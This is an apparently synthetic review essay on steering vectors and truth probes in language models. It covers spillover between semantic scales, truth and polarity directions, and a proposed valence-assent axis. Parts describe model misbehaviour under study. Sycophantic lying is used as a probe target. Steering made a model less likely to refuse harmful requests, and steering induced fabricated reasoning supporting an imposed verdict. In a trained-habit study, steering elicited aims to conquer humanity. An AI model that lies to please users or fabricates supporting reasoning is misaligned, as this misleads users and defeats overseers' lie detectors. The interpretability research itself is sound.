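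Simple geometry predicts what should happen to the readings. Let w be the hidden state at "piano", f the unit vector pointing from ugly to beautiful, and g the unit vector pointing from hard to soft. The soft–hard reading is the product g · w. Steering by a strength α along f changes it to

g · (w + αf) = g · w + α cos(f, g).

Kozlowski and Boutyline set α to 0.33 times the length of the hidden state. If the cosine between the beautiful–ugly and soft–hard directions is 0.3, steering along the first raises the beautiful–ugly reading by 0.33 of that length and the soft–hard reading by 0.33 × 0.3, or about 0.10 of it. If the two directions were at right angles, the soft–hard reading would not change.

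The change in the readings follows from the definition of a projection. The experiments found that the models' answers change in the same way. The cosine between two scales strongly predicted both the sign and the size of the spillover, and Qwen3 1.7B and 32B gave similar results.

The same arithmetic shows how evaluation gets into descriptive scales. Let e be the unit vector from bad to good, and suppose, for illustration, that f and g have cosines of 0.6 and 0.5 with e and nothing else in common. The cosine between f and g is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, as in the example above, and all of the spillover from beauty to softness passes through e. Steering along g to make the piano softer would also make it better, by half as much. But if the researcher first subtracted f's component along e, steering along the remainder would not change softness.

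Two scales may also overlap in potency or activity. To measure the evaluative share of the spillover directly, one could remove good–bad from every scale direction, repeat the steering and see how much spillover is left. Kozlowski and Boutyline do not report this test. Their principal components suggest that the evaluative share is large, but they give no figure for it.

Spillover was much smaller in the 70B model, but steering also had only about a tenth of the effect on the scale it was aimed at. The smaller spillover therefore doesn't by itself show that larger models keep their scales apart. Kozlowski and Boutyline conclude that the large model is harder to steer in general. This is probably right, since weaker steering should shrink the intended effect and the spillover in the same proportion. The large model's scales also seem somewhat more independent, since their first three components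 account for 33% of the variance instead of 45%, but that difference is too small to explain a tenfold drop.

Two features of the design may have contributed to the drop. The researchers steered the large model halfway through its layers and the small one at 30%, and by the halfway point the model may already have copied much of the relevant information from "piano" to later tokens. Measuring effects in probability also makes them look small when the probability is near 0 or 1 and has little room to move. Kozlowski and Boutyline found that many effects in Qwen3 1.7B that looked like zero in probability were substantial on a logarithmic scale.

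### A flaw or a faithful copy

An engineer who wants to adjust one property at a time will regard spillover as a defect, and Braun (2025) takes roughly this view in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Braun calls two directions entangled if they are not at right angles, and points out that only directions at right angles can vary independently. But Braun allows that some entanglement may be inherent in the properties. Toxic text usually has negative sentiment, so a model that kept toxicity and sentiment wholly separate would miss that correlation.

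Kozlowski and Boutyline argue that models use the angles between directions to encode how properties are related. The idea goes back to the 1980s, when neural network researchers argued that overlapping representations are useful because they let a network generalise. If soft things are usually pleasant, a model that represents softness as slightly good can reasonably predict that an unfamiliar soft thing is pleasant.

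The best evidence for this view is an earlier study of token embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent each token before the model's first layer. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) used the same survey but kept only the 301 words that form a single token, along with 28 scales. In Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters, projections onto the scale directions correlated with human ratings at about 0.3 to 0.7. Good–bad had the largest weight in the first principal component in all three models. The second component was closer to vividness than to potency, with blank–colourful and bland–savoury at the top, and the third was roughly activity.

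Context cannot have produced this structure, because a token's embedding is the same in every text. In the 12B model, many pairs of scale directions had cosines below 0.05, and many others were between 0.1 and 0.3. These cosines correlated at 0.76 with the correlations between the same scales in the survey. Chance overlap between directions in a crowded space would not match the pattern of human ratings so well.

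Kozlowski and colleagues also steered the embeddings by moving a word's vector along one scale by 35% of its length, then restoring the original length. They then asked the model about the word on another scale, averaging over ten antonym pairs and both orders of the two options. Moving "winter" toward "beautiful", for instance, made the model more likely to call it kind. The effect on the second scale again tracked the cosine between the two scales, and reached about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned scales in the smallest model.

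Kozlowski and colleagues then tested the effect of removing the overlap by whitening, which rescales the space so that the token vectors vary equally in every direction and no two dimensions are correlated. Other researchers had proposed whitening to reduce side effects. It lowered the average correlation with human ratings by about 20%, and they infer that the overlap reflects the structure of meaning rather than noise.

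That inference is plausible, but whitening changes the whole space, not just the evaluative overlap between scales. It also magnifies dimensions along which tokens hardly vary, where noise is likely to be a larger share of the variation. Some of the 20% may have nothing to do with evaluation. Subtracting only the good–bad component from each descriptive scale would be a cleaner test.

The two views are also less opposed than they sound, because human associations mix evaluation with description. A model can copy them well on average and still go wrong on a particular word. People know that a diamond is both beautiful and hard. If steering "diamond" towards beautiful made a model more likely to call it soft, the result would be a poor match for human judgement, even though beauty and softness go together across the vocabulary. Both studies average spillover over hundreds of words, so they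 can't show how often such errors happen. Both also measure associations, and a model might associate "diamond" with softness after steering but still answer correctly that a diamond scratches glass.

Either way, a probe for a descriptive property may respond to how good something is, and a probe for good and bad may respond to softness or warmth.

### Side effects that angles do not explain

Steering can also have side effects on whole responses. Braun cites a case in which steering a model towards positive sentiment made it less likely to refuse harmful requests. The cosines between directions predict such effects poorly, and subtracting the overlap does not prevent them well, so overlapping directions are not the whole explanation.

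Angles explained less than a quarter of the spillover between the behaviours that Ong and colleagues studied, far less than the word-scale results would suggest. Ong and colleagues steered every token of a long response, whereas a word association needs only one adjective as its answer. A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variance in the behaviours' side effects, and it ran from elaborate to terse answers, not from good to bad. Evaluation therefore need not be the main component shared by all of a model's behaviours, even though it is for adjective scales.

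Ong and colleagues predicted side effects better by dropping the assumption that one vector both produces a behaviour and detects it. For each behaviour they used a steering direction v and a separate probe r, which reads the behaviour from hidden states four or five layers later. They also fitted a matrix W that estimates how a change at the first layer will look when it reaches the second. The predicted effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is then

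(Wvᵢ) · rⱼ.

Unlike a cosine, this formula gives a different number when i and j are swapped, so it can allow for i affecting j differently from how j affects i. For the largest predicted effects, the formula got the sign right 68 to 78% of the time, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common sign.

Two behaviours can be linked even when their directions do not overlap. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on documents about fictitious characters with two unrelated habits. One character, Ducky, explains science in the manner of a rubber duck and discourages people from having friends. After this training, the model showed neither habit. The researchers then steered it towards the first habit and measured the second. They then removed the steering direction's component along the second habit's direction and steered again.

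| Steered towards | Habit that also appeared | Highest rate | Highest rate with overlap removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring owls | Preferring acacia trees | 60% | 70% |
| Interest in quantum mechanics | Aiming to conquer humanity | 90% | 80% |
| Explaining science like a rubber duck | Discouraging friendships | 70% | 60% |

The second habit never appeared without steering, or when Hahm and colleagues steered a model that had not seen the documents. The rates are the highest from a search over many layers and steering strengths, and most settings produced lower rates, so the small differences between the last two columns mean little. But removing the overlap clearly didn't eliminate the link between the habits. The model had learned to associate the two, and later layers may produce the second once the first is present.

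The same could happen with evaluation. If a model has learned that soft things are pleasant, steering it toward "soft" might also lead it to describe an object as pleasant, even if the soft–hard direction has no evaluative component. Having descriptive and evaluative directions at right angles therefore doesn't guarantee that steering one will leave the other unchanged in the model's writing.

Overlap can also come from the way researchers build their directions. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) took the difference of means between answers to medical research questions and answers to everyday requests. Steering Qwen2.5-7B along this direction introduced themes ranging from immune signalling and mouse experiments to fuel consumption in heavy traffic. They then matched individual hidden states from the two groups and used the differences to train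 a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a learned list, here of 16. Some of the 16 had much narrower effects, such as introducing talk of cell signalling or medical treatment.

Hiramatsu and colleagues repeated this with a dataset of safe and unsafe answers, using two models and two layers of each. In seven of the eight combinations, the component directions they kept had more consistent effects on average than the original difference of means. They kept only components that passed several rounds of screening by other language models, and they acknowledge that this screening explains part of the improvement.

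This suggests a more modest reading of the word-scale experiments. The beautiful–ugly direction may combine several things the model represents separately, including evaluation, and the soft–hard direction may be a similar combination. Their cosine would then show that the two directions share a component, not that the model fails to distinguish beauty from softness. *SteeringSafety* (2025) reports a result that fits this reading. In Llama-3.1-8B, it compared two directions against one type of hallucination, each found by a different method. The direction from PCA reduced a second type of hallucination, while the one from a difference of means made it worse. The model and the target were the same, so the difference must come from what each method put into its direction.

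Steering can also fail without any entanglement. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 2 7B on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering made the intended answer less likely for about a third of the questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across sets. These failures were most common where the differences between individual pairs of examples pointed in scattered directions. The steering vector is the average of those differences, so when they are scattered it may not correspond to any single property of the model.

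Checking for this fault requires the cosines among the individual differences that make up a direction, which show whether the direction is coherent. The cosine between two finished directions, used to check for entanglement, shows only how those directions are related. In Llama-3.2-1B, for example, the direction from neutral to bad news had the opposite of its expected effect, and it might be incoherent or entangled with something else. Comparing the differences from the separate scenarios would help to decide which.

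## Truth probes tested from one subject to another

To assent to a statement is to accept it as true, and a model can do this on any subject. It might accept both that Paris is in France and that humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes, just as it might approve of both a film and a tax. Researchers have spent longer testing whether models represent assent separately from subject matter than they have spent on any other attitude. Assent is also easier to test, because people agree much more about facts like the location of Paris than about whether a tax is good.

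A model might track truth across subjects because doing so helps it predict the next sentence. In ordinary text, true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer transformer on artificial data with this pattern. It memorised individual facts within a few steps. Much later, it began to separate true from false along a line in its internal representations, and its predictions improved. This toy model shows how a truth direction could arise, but not how general such a direction is in a large model.

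### The first truth directions

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a truth direction without telling their probe which statements were true. They turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, one with the answer "Yes" and one with the answer "No". From each hidden state they subtracted the average for its answer word, so that the word itself could not separate the two groups. They then trained a linear probe that gives the "Yes" statement a probability p⁺ of being true and the "No" statement a probability p⁻, by minimising

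(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite answers. The second is small when one of them is close to 0, so it stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to every answer. Across ten datasets and five models, the probe averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels.

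One dataset paired two copies of each Amazon review, one labelled "Positive" and the other "Negative". A probe trained on these pairs averaged 71.8% when transferred to other tasks, slightly more than probes trained on each task separately. Burns and colleagues inferred that models may have a "task-agnostic" representation of truth. The probe had to detect whether the label fitted the review, not just whether the reviewer approved of the product. Both statements in a pair contain the same review, so a probe that tracked only the review's sentiment would give them the same probability and fail the consistency term.

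Their scoring was generous, however. The method does not determine which end of the direction means "true", so for each test set they reported whichever choice scored better. A probe that sorted a new task exactly backwards would have scored as well as one that sorted it correctly. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) raises the further problem that the method may find some other prominent difference between the paired statements instead of knowledge.

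*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) tested LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on labelled statements about deliberately narrow subjects, such as the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. Statements about Spanish words and about numbers have almost nothing in common except that they can be true or false. In the two larger models, probes trained only on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another classified the Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy.

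A truth probe might transfer between subjects by detecting how probable a text is. True translations are usually probable, and the correlation between truth and probability in the translation dataset was 0.95. For negated translations the correlation was −0.89, because a model still predicts the correct translation of a Spanish word after "not", just as it predicts "France" after "The city of Paris is not in". Marks and Tegmark trained a probe to separate likely from unlikely text, and it did worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability were negatively correlated. The truth probes therefore used more than probability.

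Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the directions affect the model's judgments. They placed a Spanish translation after two labelled examples and asked the model to label it "TRUE" or "FALSE". At the end of the translation, they added or subtracted a direction found on other data. An effect of 0 in the table means no change, and 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labelled true ones, or labelled true statements "FALSE" as confidently as it labelled false ones.

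| Source of the direction (LLaMA-2-13B) | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 |

A direction found on cities thus controlled most of the model's verdicts on Spanish words. The two methods classified the translations about equally well but differed in how much they changed the verdicts, which is another case where similar accuracy did not bring similar control. These results need caution because a direction for likely text (third row) also changed many verdicts. Truth and probability nearly coincide in the translations, so this test separates them poorly.

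### Negated statements and the polarity direction

The early probes often failed on negated statements. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed that probes trained on plain statements could not classify their negations, which cast doubt on whether the probes had found truth. Marks and Tegmark saw the same problem in LLaMA-2-13B. In its early layers, the direction from false to true for statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions were roughly at right angles in later layers and lined up in layers after that.

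Their explanation is that a probe mixes truth with a second feature that agrees with truth in the training set but disagrees with it elsewhere. For example, the close association between "Paris" and "France" goes with truth in a plain statement but with falsehood in its negation. The same problem can arise without negation. A probe trained only on "x is larger than y" could detect that the first number is larger, and would then get every "x is smaller than y" statement wrong. In the 13B model, true and false statements in these two sets did separate in opposite directions, but in the 70B model they separated in the same direction.

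Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this into a general account. In models from several families, they found that true and false statements separate within a plane. One direction in the plane, t_G, separates true from false whether or not the statement contains a negation. The other, the polarity direction t_P, separates them too but reverses for negated statements. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The part of the hidden state that depends on truth is then roughly

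τ · t_G + τ · s · t_P.

The direction from false to true is t_G + t_P for plain statements and t_G − t_P for negated ones. If the two components are at right angles and have lengths G and P, the cosine between these directions is

(G² − P²) / (G² + P²).

The cosine is close to −1 when polarity dominates, 0 when the components are equally strong, and close to 1 when truth dominates. When it is close to −1, a probe trained on plain statements reverses the labels of negated ones. A difference of means over equal numbers of plain and negated statements cancels t_P and leaves t_G, which explains why adding negations to the training data helps. Bürger and colleagues used the general direction t_G to build a lie detector with 94% accuracy, both on simple factual statements and on lies that models told in realistic scenarios.

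In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) measured the two components at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, polarity explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction only about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and by layer 16 the general direction explained more. If these shares stand in for P² and G², the formula gives a cosine of about −0.58 at layer 7, about 0 at layer 12, and a positive value by layer 16. Marks and Tegmark saw the same sequence in a different model.

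Between layers 4 and 10, probes trained on plain statements about cities classified almost all new plain statements correctly and almost all negated ones incorrectly. In the middle layers, they worked on both. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the plane is a transitional stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed property of how it represents truth. Bürger and colleagues had examined this model at layer 12, where the two components are equal. In GPT-2 small, the sentiment direction also reflected negations such as "never fail" only after several layers, so a probe for approval could misread negated statements too if researchers apply it at too early a layer.

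Larger models seem to form the general representation more reliably. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on negations. The probes beat chance on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Beating chance is a weak standard, however, and the 8B model was probed around layer 12, so some of its failures may reflect the choice of layer. Probes on a copy of the 8B model with random weights reached AUCs of only 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 on the trained model, so the probes' success depended on what the model had learned.

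### Nearly orthogonal directions across tasks

A direction that separates true statements from false ones even when they are negated could still differ between kinds of question. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes on seven tasks, including trivia, biology questions and mathematical word problems. A model answered each question, another model marked the answers, and the probe predicted from the first model's hidden state at the end whether the answer was correct. In Qwen 2.5 7B, probes transferred among the trivia-style tasks but mostly failed between trivia, biology and mathematics. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and sparse probes, which use as few dimensions as possible, used almost entirely different dimensions for different tasks.

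"Orthogonal" is too strong for cosines that may be as high as 0.5. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, unrelated directions typically have cosines within about 0.02 of zero. Two directions with a cosine of 0.5 would share half of their squared length if each consisted of a shared component and one specific to its task. Azizian and colleagues also found that adding up the seven probes' weights worked about as well as training one probe on all the tasks. This result is consistent with both orthogonal and overlapping directions, because adding directions that share a component strengthens that component. Azizian and colleagues argue instead that overlapping directions would have interfered with one another.

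Their evidence from transfer is stronger. A probe trained on six tasks did substantially worse on the seventh than one trained on the seventh itself. So did the best weighted combination of the six separate probes. A more complex network that could send different inputs to different probes still did worse than the probe trained on the seventh task.

These experiments test probes for whether an answer is correct, which is not quite the same as whether the model assents to it. A model may assent to its wrong answers as much as to its right ones. A probe for correctness must then rely on something else, such as signs of doubt or of a difficult question, and those could well differ between biology and arithmetic.

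Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, had already obtained better transfer by training on more tasks. A probe trained on one dataset, TruthfulQA, scored 82% there but only 54% on average on eight others. Training on more than 40 datasets raised accuracy on unseen tasks to about 70%, still well below what probes achieve on their own subjects. An average of ten examples per dataset was enough for high performance, so adding datasets helped much more than adding examples, as expected if different subjects share a common truth component. Many of the wrong answers came from multiple-choice options or from another model, so the probe mostly judged text that the tested model had not written.

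Truth probes can transfer poorly even within one subject. Poulis and colleagues kept the subject fixed and made the statements harder, for example by claiming that exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. A probe trained on lists of two cities was nearly perfect on them but had an AUC of only 0.57 on lists of five, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on lists of five. A probe trained on one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" transferred better despite the change of subject, averaging 0.96 on simple statements about cities.

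The prompt also affected the directions. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement and "Answer:" after it, the new truth direction was almost perpendicular to the original. With the question alone, it stayed close to the original. This suggests that part of the change came from the model preparing to answer, though a nonsense prefix with "Answer:" changed the direction less than the real question with "Answer:" did.

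### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these results. They hypothesize that models have truth directions of every degree of generality, from some that work in every domain to others that work in only one. They tested this mainly on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with five kinds of statements: definitional (a triangle has three sides), empirical (humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes), logical (if a = b and b = c, then a = c), fictional (Peter Pan can fly) and ethical.

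The ethical set contains short descriptions of acts, and in its prompts the assistant replies "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong". These prompts suggest that the probe detects whether a verdict is correct, regardless of whether it condemns the act or clears it. But the paper elsewhere defines ethical truth as "behaviors generally recognized as ethical". If the labels followed that definition, good transfer from facts to ethics would instead suggest that truth and goodness share an axis.

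Two more datasets concern lies. The first covers sycophantic lying, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. The researchers recorded the model's answers to multiple-choice science questions, then asked again with the biography of a supposed expert who favoured a particular option. They counted a switch to the expert's option as a lie, and compared these cases with ones in which the expert favoured the model's original answer. In the second dataset, the expectation-inverted set, the user asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects false statements, so the researchers labelled the true ones as lies.

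Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth transferred well to the other four. They performed close to chance on both kinds of lie, with AUCs of about 0.55. A single probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them.

On the inverted set, a probe that tracked literal truth would get the labels backwards and score close to 0. The probes scored 0.55, so they tracked neither literal truth nor compliance with the user's expectation. The instruction to play a dishonest person must have changed the hidden states enough to disrupt the probes. Some trace of literal truth remained, since a probe trained on the inverted labels scored only about 0.28 on the ordinary statements.

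The joint probe's success is also weaker evidence than it seems. Its training data included both kinds of lie, so its results on them do not show transfer to an unseen domain. A sum of unrelated local directions could fit all the training domains and still fail on a new one. Ying and colleagues rightly caution that even a broadly trained detector may miss a new type of deception.

### A cosine weighted by the data

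To explain which probes transfer, Ying and colleagues compare their weight vectors with the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, the measure behind the 98% figure for explained variation in transfer. For probes with weights w_A and w_B it is

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √[(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)],

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states in the test data, which records how much they vary along each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. If Σ is replaced by the identity matrix, the formula gives the ordinary cosine.

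The formula gives the correlation between the scores that probes A and B assign to the same texts. Probe A gives each text the score w_A · h, where h is the text's hidden state, and probe B gives it w_B · h. The numerator is the covariance of these two scores, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations. If the correlation is 1, the probes rank the texts identically and therefore have the same AUC.

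Suppose hidden states have only two dimensions, which vary independently with variances of 100 and 0.01, and two probes have weights w_A = (1, 3) and w_B = (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they look almost opposite. Their variance-weighted cosine is (100 − 0.09)/(100 + 0.09), or about 0.998, because they differ only in their weights on the second dimension, along which the texts hardly vary. Training leaves the weights on such dimensions largely arbitrary. The ordinary cosine was close to zero both for definitional and empirical truth, where transfer reached 0.99, and for sycophancy and definitional truth, where transfer was only 0.60.

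The measure succeeds partly by construction. Probe B, trained on the test domain, separates true from false there almost perfectly, so a probe whose scores correlate with B's will nearly always separate them too. The measure also requires a probe for the target domain, so it can't predict transfer to a subject without labels. It is still relevant to Azizian and colleagues' result, because the ordinary cosine explained only 35% of the variation in transfer in their data. Reweighting the cosine might make some of their directions look less orthogonal, but the probes that failed to transfer would still fail.

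### Erasing the shared directions first

Ying and colleagues separated general from local directions in two stages, with a method based on iterative nullspace projection. In the first stage they train a probe on all domains together and obtain a unit direction v. They then remove it by replacing every hidden state h with

h − (h · v)v,

and train a new probe on what remains. Repeating this gives a series of general directions at right angles to one another. The first had accuracies from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on a benchmark about concealing insider trading, and the next few also worked across domains.

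They then did the same for smaller groups of domains, such as definitional, empirical and fictional truth, to remove directions that only some domains share. In the second stage, they trained a probe on one domain at a time, using hidden states with all the shared directions removed. Most of the resulting directions were accurate in their own domain and close to chance in the others. The model therefore has domain-specific information about truth that ordinary transfer tests do not reveal, because a probe trained on a single domain also uses the shared directions. The paper's main text and appendix disagree about whether the researchers removed 14 or 22 shared directions. Both numbers are large for data with fewer than 100 effective dimensions.

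Another experiment looked for truth directions shared by several domains but not all. The researchers erased everything that linearly predicts one kind of truth, retrained the other probes and checked where they still transferred. Each probe still worked perfectly in its own domain, but transferred to some domains and failed on others, depending on which kind of truth had been erased. The researchers then fitted a model that assigns a capacity to every possible group of domains. The largest capacities went to groups of three to six domains, such as ethical, definitional and logical truth together, rather than to single domains or the group of all domains.

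This complicates the picture of each topic's direction as a shared component plus a local one, because there may be many components, each shared by a different set of topics. Correct verdicts on conduct, for example, may share one component with definitions and another with facts. A probe's success on a new subject would then depend on which of these components the subject involves. The exact sizes of the fitted capacities mean little because they assume that each shared component adds a fixed amount to performance, but the selective failures do not depend on that assumption.

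### Reading truth and changing answers

To test whether the directions influence a model's output, Ying and colleagues used them to steer the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one. Domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, increasing the odds in favour of the correct answer by about 5%, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07, reducing those odds by about 7%. Both effects grew to around 0.1 on questions where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer.

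The general direction made both the right and wrong answers more likely, but had a larger effect on the wrong one. Most of the effective local directions worked by making the wrong answer less likely. Ying and colleagues suggest that a general probe may be a sum of local directions, and that only those local directions affect the output. If so, a general direction could be useful for monitoring a model even if the model never uses it as a single quantity.

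The steering result is too weak to establish this. The questions were all factual, which favoured directions from factual datasets, whereas the general direction also had to fit sycophantic lying. That may be why the general direction failed, since the direction specific to sycophancy did even more damage. The effects were also small throughout.

Marks and Tegmark's experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion, since a direction found on statements about cities reversed many of the model's true/false labels for statements about Spanish words. But their model only had to label a complete statement, whereas Ying and colleagues' model had to recall the answer. A direction might control whether a model labels a statement true without supplying the fact that makes it true. If so, the same direction could work across subjects even if the knowledge behind the labels is specific to each one.

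### Sycophancy before and after post-training

Developers turn a text-predicting model into a chat model through post-training, which trains it further to follow instructions and please users. Ying and colleagues compared models before and after this stage. Probes trained on the four non-ethical kinds of truth detected sycophantic lying with an AUC of 0.74 in both Llama-70B and Llama-8B before post-training, and 0.62 and 0.59 respectively after it. Directions for truth and for sycophantic lying were also less similar in the chat models. Two Qwen models showed the same pattern, but only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily.

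They propose that this shift may explain why chat models are more sycophantic. But the study only compares models and doesn't test whether changing the geometry changes sycophancy, so the shift could equally be a by-product of whatever makes chat models more sycophantic.

It is also uncertain whether all the sycophantic answers were lies. The dataset treats the model's first answer as its belief, even after a supposed physics professor has disagreed. Llama-70B switched in only 8.5% of cases, and more often when it had been less confident or wrong. It might have sincerely deferred to the expert, as a person might, and then a truth probe that detected no lie would be right. The results were similar when the analysis was limited to questions where the model had been confident, and when it was limited to those the model had first answered correctly. This makes simple ignorance a less likely explanation,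 but the model could still have sincerely changed its mind on those questions.

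## One axis for approval and for agreement that something is true

In 2025, Lu, Song and Wang argued that a single line in a language model's hidden states, which they call the Valence-Assent Axis, tracks both how good something is and whether the model accepts a statement as true. If they are correct, a model's support for a tax and its agreement that b comes before c in the alphabet would both be positions on this axis. The sentiment and truth directions that other researchers found separately would then each partly capture the same axis.

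### Finding and steering the axis

Lu and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with 175 statements of opinion on 40 topics, such as "Abortion should be a legal option," and instructed it to answer A if it supported the statement and B if it opposed it. They recorded the hidden state at the last token for 134 statements on 30 of the topics, chosen so that the model supported about as many statements as it opposed. The axis is the first principal component of these hidden states. At layer 28, about 60% of the way through the network, it explained 26.3% of their variance, and a statement's position on it correlated at 0.892 with the model's decision.

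The model also rated each statement from 0 (complete opposition) to 9 (complete support). Lu and colleagues looked for layers where both formats gave a similar first component, so that the axis would not depend on the letters A and B. At layer 28 the two components correlated at 0.761.

They then steered the model along the axis at every token. This made the model support more of the statements, but their choice of steering strengths partly guaranteed that result, because they used only the range over which average support rose steadily. The effects on other tasks are better evidence. Steering towards support also made the model judge news headlines as more positive, both when it answered with a letter (M for positive, N for negative) and when it gave a rating from 0 to 9.

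In another test, the prompt was a row of Xs followed by two words as options, with no question about either. In 80 pairs, one word was favourable and the other unfavourable, such as "safe" and "dangerous". Steering moved the model's choice towards the favourable word in these pairs, but did not move its choices between neutral words such as "apple" and "banana".

To compare the axis with valence and truth, Lu and colleagues built two more axes in the same way. They built one from words that the model classified as "Positive" or "Negative", and the other from claims about the alphabet, such as that a comes before b, which the model classified as "right" or "wrong". Readings on the original axis correlated at 0.964 with those on the word axis and at 0.995 with those on the alphabet axis.

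Readings on the alphabet questions followed what a model accepted more closely than what was true. Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, two of the seven other models that Lu and colleagues tested, answered only 51% of these questions correctly. The readings perfectly separated claims each model called "right" from those it called "wrong" (AUC 1.000), but they separated true claims from false ones less well (AUC 0.887 and 0.706). "Assent" is therefore a better name than "truth" for this side of the axis.

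### Reasoning that follows the steering

Lu and colleagues also steered models that had to write out their reasoning before answering. One question was whether more than 20% of Americans have passports. Without steering, Qwen2.5-14B wrote that about 43% of American adults have one and answered "Yes". With the strongest steering towards "No", it wrote that fewer than 20% have valid passports and answered "No". With the weakest steering towards "No", it repeated the 43% figure, concluded that more than 20% do have passports, and answered "No" anyway.

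Lu and colleagues call the strongly steered answer a coherent hallucination because its reasoning is false but supports the verdict. They call the weakly steered answer contradictory reasoning. On 30 factual questions, steering against the truth made coherent hallucinations more likely in all eight models. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis subordinates reasoning, so the model produces an argument for whatever verdict the steering imposes.

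The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. In the statistical model of the factual questions, going from no steering to full steering against the truth multiplied the odds, relative to sound reasoning, of a coherent hallucination by about 19, of contradictory reasoning by about 15, and of reasoning that was both false and inconsistent with the answer by about 18. The uncertainty ranges of these estimates overlap heavily. Steering clearly changes the facts that a model cites as well as its final answer, but it seems to make reasoning worse in several ways at once, rather than mainly making the model cite false facts that support its answer.

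In a more open task, models critically evaluated 30 debatable statements, including "Aliens have visited Earth", and ended with a one-sentence conclusion in their own words. Steering moved both the reasoning and the conclusion from opposition towards support.

### Similar readings from different vectors

The correlations of 0.964 and 0.995 suggest that the three axes are nearly the same line, but they compare the axes' readings on one set of hidden states. The variance-weighted cosine that Ying and colleagues used for truth probes does the same, and vectors that point in quite different directions can score highly on it.

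The axis accounts for 26.3% of the variance in Qwen2.5-14B's hidden states, which have 5,120 dimensions. If the other 73.7% were spread evenly over the remaining dimensions, a vector with a cosine of only 0.1 to the axis would give readings that correlate with the axis's readings at 0.97. Real hidden states vary less evenly, but the example shows that a high correlation between readings is weak evidence that two vectors point in similar directions.

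In their supplement, Lu and colleagues also compare the vectors themselves by correlating their coordinates, which is nearly the same as taking their cosine. The table gives both measures, with the models ordered by how deep in the network the axis lies.

| Model | Depth of axis | Valence: readings | Valence: vectors | Truth: readings | Truth: vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 0.985 | 0.555 | 0.741 | 0.382 |
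| Mistral-7B | 45% | 0.873 | 0.327 | 0.947 | 0.521 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54% | 0.993 | 0.677 | 0.950 | 0.511 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60% | 0.964 | 0.556 | 0.995 | 0.640 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66% | 0.950 | 0.595 | 0.988 | 0.606 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67% | 0.992 | 0.684 | 0.989 | 0.660 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 0.861 | 0.473 | 0.994 | 0.526 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 74% | 0.991 | 0.617 | 0.999 | 0.804 |

Unrelated vectors would have a similarity close to zero, so the overlap is real and large. But if the arrangement is mixed here too, the similarities of 0.556 and 0.640 in Qwen2.5-14B mean that about 44% and 36% of each vector's squared length, respectively, lies outside the shared component.

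### Judging the content or preparing to say yes

It is harder to determine what the common component represents. Lu and colleagues took every axis from the last token of a prompt that requires a verdict. In all the prompts they list, the approving or accepting answer is A, M, a high number, "Positive", "right" or "Yes". The model's judgment of the content therefore always coincides with its preparation of an affirmative answer.

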